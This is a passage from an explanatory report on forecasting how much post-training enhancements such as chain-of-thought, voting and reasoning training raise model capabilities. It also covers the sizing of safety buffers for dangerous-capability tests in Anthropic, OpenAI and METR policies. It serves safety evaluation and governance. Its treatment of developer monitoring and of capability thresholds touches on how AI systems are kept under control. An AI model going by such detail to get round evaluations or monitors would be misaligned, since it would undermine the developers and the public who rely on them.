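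They fitted this to 85 models and tested it on 21 others trained on far more text for their size. Its typical relative error was 8.4%, compared with 2.8% for a simpler formula that predicted a measure of error directly. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Another approach estimates a model's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives each model *i* an ability θ_i and each question *j* a difficulty z_j, and sets the chance of a right answer to σ(θ_i − z_j), where σ is the logistic function. The paper estimated the difficulties from eight models, then forecast the coverage of four others from only 50 samples per question, more accurately than those samples alone allowed. Ability measured on the 2024 AIME competition also gave good forecasts for the 2025 competition.

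In a separate experiment on models of up to a billion parameters, Truong and colleagues found that ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Combining the two results would make it possible to forecast a model's coverage before it is trained, but only on questions whose difficulty is already known from other models. Truong and colleagues haven't tested this combination, and their evidence on repeated sampling covers just 12 models and 120 questions.

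The formula also implies that two models with the same accuracy on a set of questions have the same coverage. This could fail if fine-tuning makes a model repeat itself more without changing its average accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports an extreme case: small instruction-tuned models gave nearly the same answer, in different words, almost every time they answered an open-ended question. The effect depended on instruction tuning, not model size, so a trend fitted across sizes would not have shown it.

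The result of voting depends on how often wrong answers coincide as well as on success rates, so even a perfect forecast of every success rate wouldn't be enough to predict it. None of these methods forecasts how often a future model's wrong answers will coincide.

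## Using the forecasts to anticipate post-training enhancements

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what people will be able to get out of it a year later, when they have better ways of running it. Forecasters can extrapolate to estimate how much a known technique will help a future model. It is much harder to estimate how much a technique that nobody has invented yet will help a current model, and data on chain-of-thought and self-consistency bear on that question only by analogy.

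The two-curve method of Ruan and colleagues addresses only the extrapolation to stronger models, because fitting the second curve requires results from weaker models using the technique. Before anyone had tried CoT, there were no such results to fit.

Forecasts of how much known techniques will help are useful while a model is still being planned or trained, because safeguards take time to build. Once the model is finished, testers don't need a forecast for a known technique because they can use the technique in the test.

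Safety testers mostly care about agents, meaning models that act over many steps, and the 2024 paper also forecasts their performance. Ruan and colleagues took published scores on two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, held out the top tenth of models on each, and fitted curves to the rest. The held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts for them were accurate, although the models used to fit the curves scored more than 10 points lower. This is encouraging, but only a handful of models were held out. The scores also came from each benchmark's own way of running a model as an agent, so a better agent program would need a new curve.

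### Forecasting o1 in the summer of 2024

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The formulas for GSM8K had been public since May, so a forecaster could have used them throughout the summer before the release.

The forecasts wouldn't have helped much in anticipating o1. The formulas take a base model's benchmark scores as input, and OpenAI didn't publish any for o1's base model. If a forecaster had guessed that it was as capable as a Llama-2 model with ten times the compute of Llama-2 70B, the formulas would have given 92% on GSM8K with CoT and 95% with a majority vote over five answers. That forecast would have been roughly right but useless, because GPT-4o already scored about that. The improvements that made o1 notable were in competition maths and graduate-level science, and the paper had curves with and without CoT only for GSM8K and BIG-Bench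 Hard.

It would have been circular to forecast the effect of o1's reasoning training by putting o1's own benchmark scores into the formulas, because those scores already include that effect.

It would have been misleading to treat o1 as a form of SC that uses more compute. Voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, but o1 was also trained, and training can change which answer is most common. The curves showed the log-odds gain from CoT growing as models improved. From this, a forecaster could fairly have concluded only that written steps were becoming more valuable, and that a method of getting models to write better ones was worth looking out for.

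Ruan and colleagues acknowledge two gaps, fine-tuning and more computation when answering, and these describe o1 quite well. But their discussion of these gaps wasn't an advance warning, because the paper's changelog dates it to 25 September 2024, thirteen days after the o1 preview.

A better clue was in the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, which includes an experiment in which language models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the models then trained on the correct ones. This improved the smallest model more than moving to a model with 22 times the training compute, and it used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training. The method is closely related to the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. A reader could have guessed that something similar would work on maths and be worth a tenfold or greater increase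 in training compute, but only by luck, because the review covers more than a dozen techniques and doesn't single this one out. The experiment also used a generous measure, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts was right.

Coverage would have been another clue. If reasoning training mainly makes a model reliable at what it can already do occasionally, as the Qwen3 experiment with reinforcement learning suggests, then the model's coverage before that training is a rough ceiling on the gain. Anyone with access to the model could have measured its coverage in early 2024. The ceiling isn't firm, because learning from a stronger model can raise it, and it doesn't show how large the gain will be. Still, coverage seems a better guide to techniques that don't exist yet than extending the CoT curve.

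Once a technique exists, forecasters can start collecting data for a second curve, and how long this takes depends on the technique. A new prompt only has to be run on some public models. The smallest set that Ruan and colleagues recommend for people with little hardware has eight, none with more than about 7 billion parameters. Reasoning training takes much more work, because somebody has to train every model in the set. The eight Qwen3 models trained this way show a fairly steady log-odds gain on AIME from 4 billion parameters upwards, which forecasters could extrapolate, but they came out in 2025, months after o1.

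### Starting protections early

Nobody can forecast unknown techniques in this way, and a test for dangerous capabilities gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because later enhancements may make the model more capable. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a safety buffer. Developers would restrict a model, or take other protective measures, at a capability level somewhat below the one they consider dangerous, so that the model should still be below the dangerous level after people improve it.

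The case for a buffer depends on how cheap enhancements are and how many people can make them. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically used less than 1% of a model's training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model like GPT-4, that would cost less than $500,000, or in some cases less than $5,000, and prompting has no upfront cost. Few organisations can train a frontier model, but many can improve one they have access to. Davidson and colleagues point out that rules for large training runs would miss most of this work.

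Post-training enhancements can be dangerous in two ways. An enhancement may make a model better at everything, including harmful tasks. Or it may help in one narrow area, as when researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware and the resulting agent planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to combine the buffer with thorough testing that uses the best available enhancements, so the buffer has to cover only later ones. A developer could create the buffer by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

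Log-odds can be used to estimate how much room the 10% rule leaves. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it succeeds half the time. A success rate of 10% is 2.2 below that in log-odds. On the fitted GSM8K curve, CoT adds 2.0 for Llama-2 70B, which would take a model from 10% to 46%, just under the limit. With ten times the compute, CoT adds 3.0, which would take it to 68%. So the rule would have left enough room for a discovery as large as CoT at the smaller scale, but not at the larger one.

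Lowering the pass mark doesn't help if the score is zero. In an early test of autonomous agents that the review describes, the agents could generally search a filesystem for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. A score of zero may mean that a model is one small improvement away from success or that it is nowhere near, and testers can't tell which from a few dozen attempts. Scoring each stage of such a task separately can reveal partial success, which testers can then measure against a lower pass mark.

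### A margin worked out on GSM8K

To see how a fixed margin can fail, suppose that GSM8K measures a dangerous capability, that scores of 85% or more are dangerous, and that nobody has discovered CoT. A cautious developer has learned that the next big technique will add 44 points to the score of a model like Llama-2 70B, which is the gain from CoT on the fitted curves. The developer subtracts 44 from 85 and decides to protect any model that scores above 41%.

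The next model has ten times the compute of Llama-2 70B. It scores 38% by direct answering, so its developer releases it without protections. Then somebody discovers CoT, which adds 54 points at this scale and raises the model's score to 92%.

The 44-point margin fails for this model only when the danger level is between 82% and 92%. If danger began at 80%, the developer would have protected every model above 36%, including this one, and if it began at 95%, the model would have been harmless even with CoT.

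With both curves, one can work out the right trigger exactly. For a danger level *D*, find the model whose score with CoT is *D* and read off its score with direct answering. Eliminating compute from the two GSM8K formulas gives the trigger *t*:

$$\ln\frac{t}{1-t} = 0.534\,\ln\frac{D}{1-D} - 1.81 .$$

The table applies this to four danger levels. The last column gives the CEG of CoT for a model at the trigger.

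| Danger level | Trigger (direct answering) | Margin in points | Margin in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 13 | 12 times |
| 50% | 14% | 36 | 46 times |
| 85% | 29% | 56 | 260 times |
| 95% | 44% | 51 | 840 times |

No single number in either of the last two columns works for all four rows. The triggers also assume exact forecasts. The CoT forecast was typically off by about 7 points, so a developer who wanted to allow for that error at a danger level of 85% would use the trigger for 78%, which is 24%.

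Stating the margin as a factor of compute lets a developer apply it before training starts, when the compute is already known, and use the same factor for a test that has no fitted curves. If a technique only shifts the log-odds line, one factor is also right at every scale, unlike a margin in points, which is wrong at most scales.

However, CoT on GSM8K changes the slope of the line, and expressing the gain in a different unit doesn't correct for this. The compute-equivalent gain for Llama-2 70B is 71. A developer who allowed for 71 times more compute would expect the larger model, which scores 38% without CoT, to reach at most 82% with it. Adding Llama-2 70B's log-odds gain of 2.0 or its gain of 44 points also gives 82%. All three estimates are 10 points below the larger model's actual score with CoT.

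A margin in compute has no baseline when a task can't be done without tools. Davidson and colleagues note that the CEG is not meaningful for a task that no model could do without the enhancement. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, however much compute went into training it, and many of the dangerous tasks that developers worry about require abilities like these.

### Whether a buffer is arbitrary

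One can object that a developer who can't forecast the gain from unknown techniques has no basis for choosing the size of the buffer. A buffer that is too small gives false comfort, while one that is too large leads developers to put expensive protections on harmless models. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra, a model with strong hacking skills, would add about 20% to its compute costs.

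The objection is right about the buffer's precise size, but it doesn't justify having no buffer. That would set the size to zero, which we know is too small, because tests can miss abilities that later techniques bring out, and those later techniques can't take away the ones people already use.

Past techniques also suggest roughly how large the buffer should be. Most of those in the 2023 review had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Of the techniques with an estimate, all but one clearly exceeded a factor of 6 on at least one benchmark. The exception was the method for choosing among AlphaCode's candidate programs, at about 6. Epoch AI's later central estimate for reasoning training was about 10. A buffer of 2 would therefore be hard to defend, and needing one of 10 would not be very surprising.

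These figures probably overstate the typical gain. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well, and to compare it with extra training compute when the comparison is flattering. This bias matters less for a safety buffer, which has to cover the best technique anyone finds for the dangerous task, not the average one. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several enhancements for the same task brings diminishing returns, so multiplying their CEGs would give too large a buffer, but they found too few studies to check.

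Forecasting works well for enhancements that just apply more of a technique testers already use. In the AlphaCode results, a model with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples, even though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Testing the small model with only a thousand samples would have badly underestimated it. To avoid this, testers could report scores at several sample counts and, as Brown did for coverage, extend the curve to the number of samples a determined attacker could generate. A buffer would then need to cover only new techniques, at least for tasks where the attacker can recognise a successful attempt.

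The best reply to the objection is that a buffer doesn't have to last forever. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch what users send and receive, notice a worrying new use, and limit or withdraw features. The buffer then has to cover only the gains that could appear before the developer notices and responds. Davidson and colleagues accept that such monitoring could reduce the need for both buffers and exhaustive testing. But nobody can withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download, so its buffer has to cover every enhancement that people will ever find, and using a single buffer for both kinds of model makes little sense.

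### What developers have written into their policies

According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version removed "a 6× buffer" and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It replaced them with a requirement to match the efforts that adversaries could be expected to make, and to give "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be, and called a precise buffer "still an aspirational goal".

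The entry doesn't state the buffer's unit, but it was presumably effective compute, which the policy used to measure the interval between tests. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute, so three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient is nine times the effective compute. A factor of 6 is small compared with the gains from the techniques above. In the GSM8K example, it would have allowed for a rise from 38% to 59%, but CoT takes that model to 92%. On BIG-Bench Hard, it would have been just enough for a discovery like CoT at the scale of Llama-2 70B, where the CEG is 5.1, but not at ten times that scale, where the CEG is 9.9. If the buffer also had to cover growth between tests, which could be up to fourfold, only a factor of 1.5 was left for new techniques.

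Dropping a number that nobody could justify was defensible, but the informal estimates that replaced it are harder for outsiders to check. A public number, even a wrong one, has some advantages over a judgement that outsiders can't see.

The version in force since 8 July 2026 has no numerical margin for later enhancements and doesn't use a fitted forecast. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, its protections and the remaining risk. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Neither trigger explicitly covers a new technique that outsiders discover for a model already on sale. Such a discovery would normally wait for the next regular report, though Anthropic could act sooner.

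OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest in wording to the argument for a buffer. It treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI tests with its most capable settings and "the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the programs that let a model use tools and work in steps. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, and says that tests should include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It also promises to account for uncertainty about later techniques and to follow new ones as they appear, but does not quantify that uncertainty.

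Some later changes do require a new assessment under this framework, such as allowing users to fine-tune an existing model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. But under a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes or distils from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Someone has to judge when there is such a reason, and a fitted estimate of how much a given kind of fine-tuning usually adds would help more with that judgment than with almost anything else in the document.

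The framework also lets OpenAI use forecasts in planning. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding, and requires extra controls during development for models it forecasts will reach the "Critical" level. The framework doesn't specify how to make these forecasts.

This caution had a practical test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which was still unreleased. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. "Cannot rule out" works as a safety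 margin stated in words. It led OpenAI to warn the public 25 days before it was sure, but outsiders cannot tell how far below the threshold a model must be before OpenAI can rule out critical capabilities. Constantin reported in mid-August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so its provisions may have changed since.

Legal requirements add fixed dates for reassessment. Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarizes the company's safety framework under that code, although OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most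 capable models, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This is the most direct provision for later enhancements in any of these policies, but it corrects assessments afterwards without leaving a margin for them in advance.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, outlines a safety framework keyed to the European code. The outline calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". A version from August 2025 (METR, 2025) bases the margins on "uncertainty levels". Neither gives a figure for the margins or a method for calculating one.

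Fitted forecasts could supply part of that method. A forecast's typical error and the spread of gains from past techniques both measure uncertainty. However, fitting a curve takes a dozen or more models, and a developer usually runs its tests for dangerous capabilities only on its own few. It could run the same tests on a dozen weaker public models, with and without each known technique, and most of these would be cheap to run. Many of them would score zero on the hardest tests, so the developer would need easier versions of the tasks, or scores for partial progress, to fit a curve.
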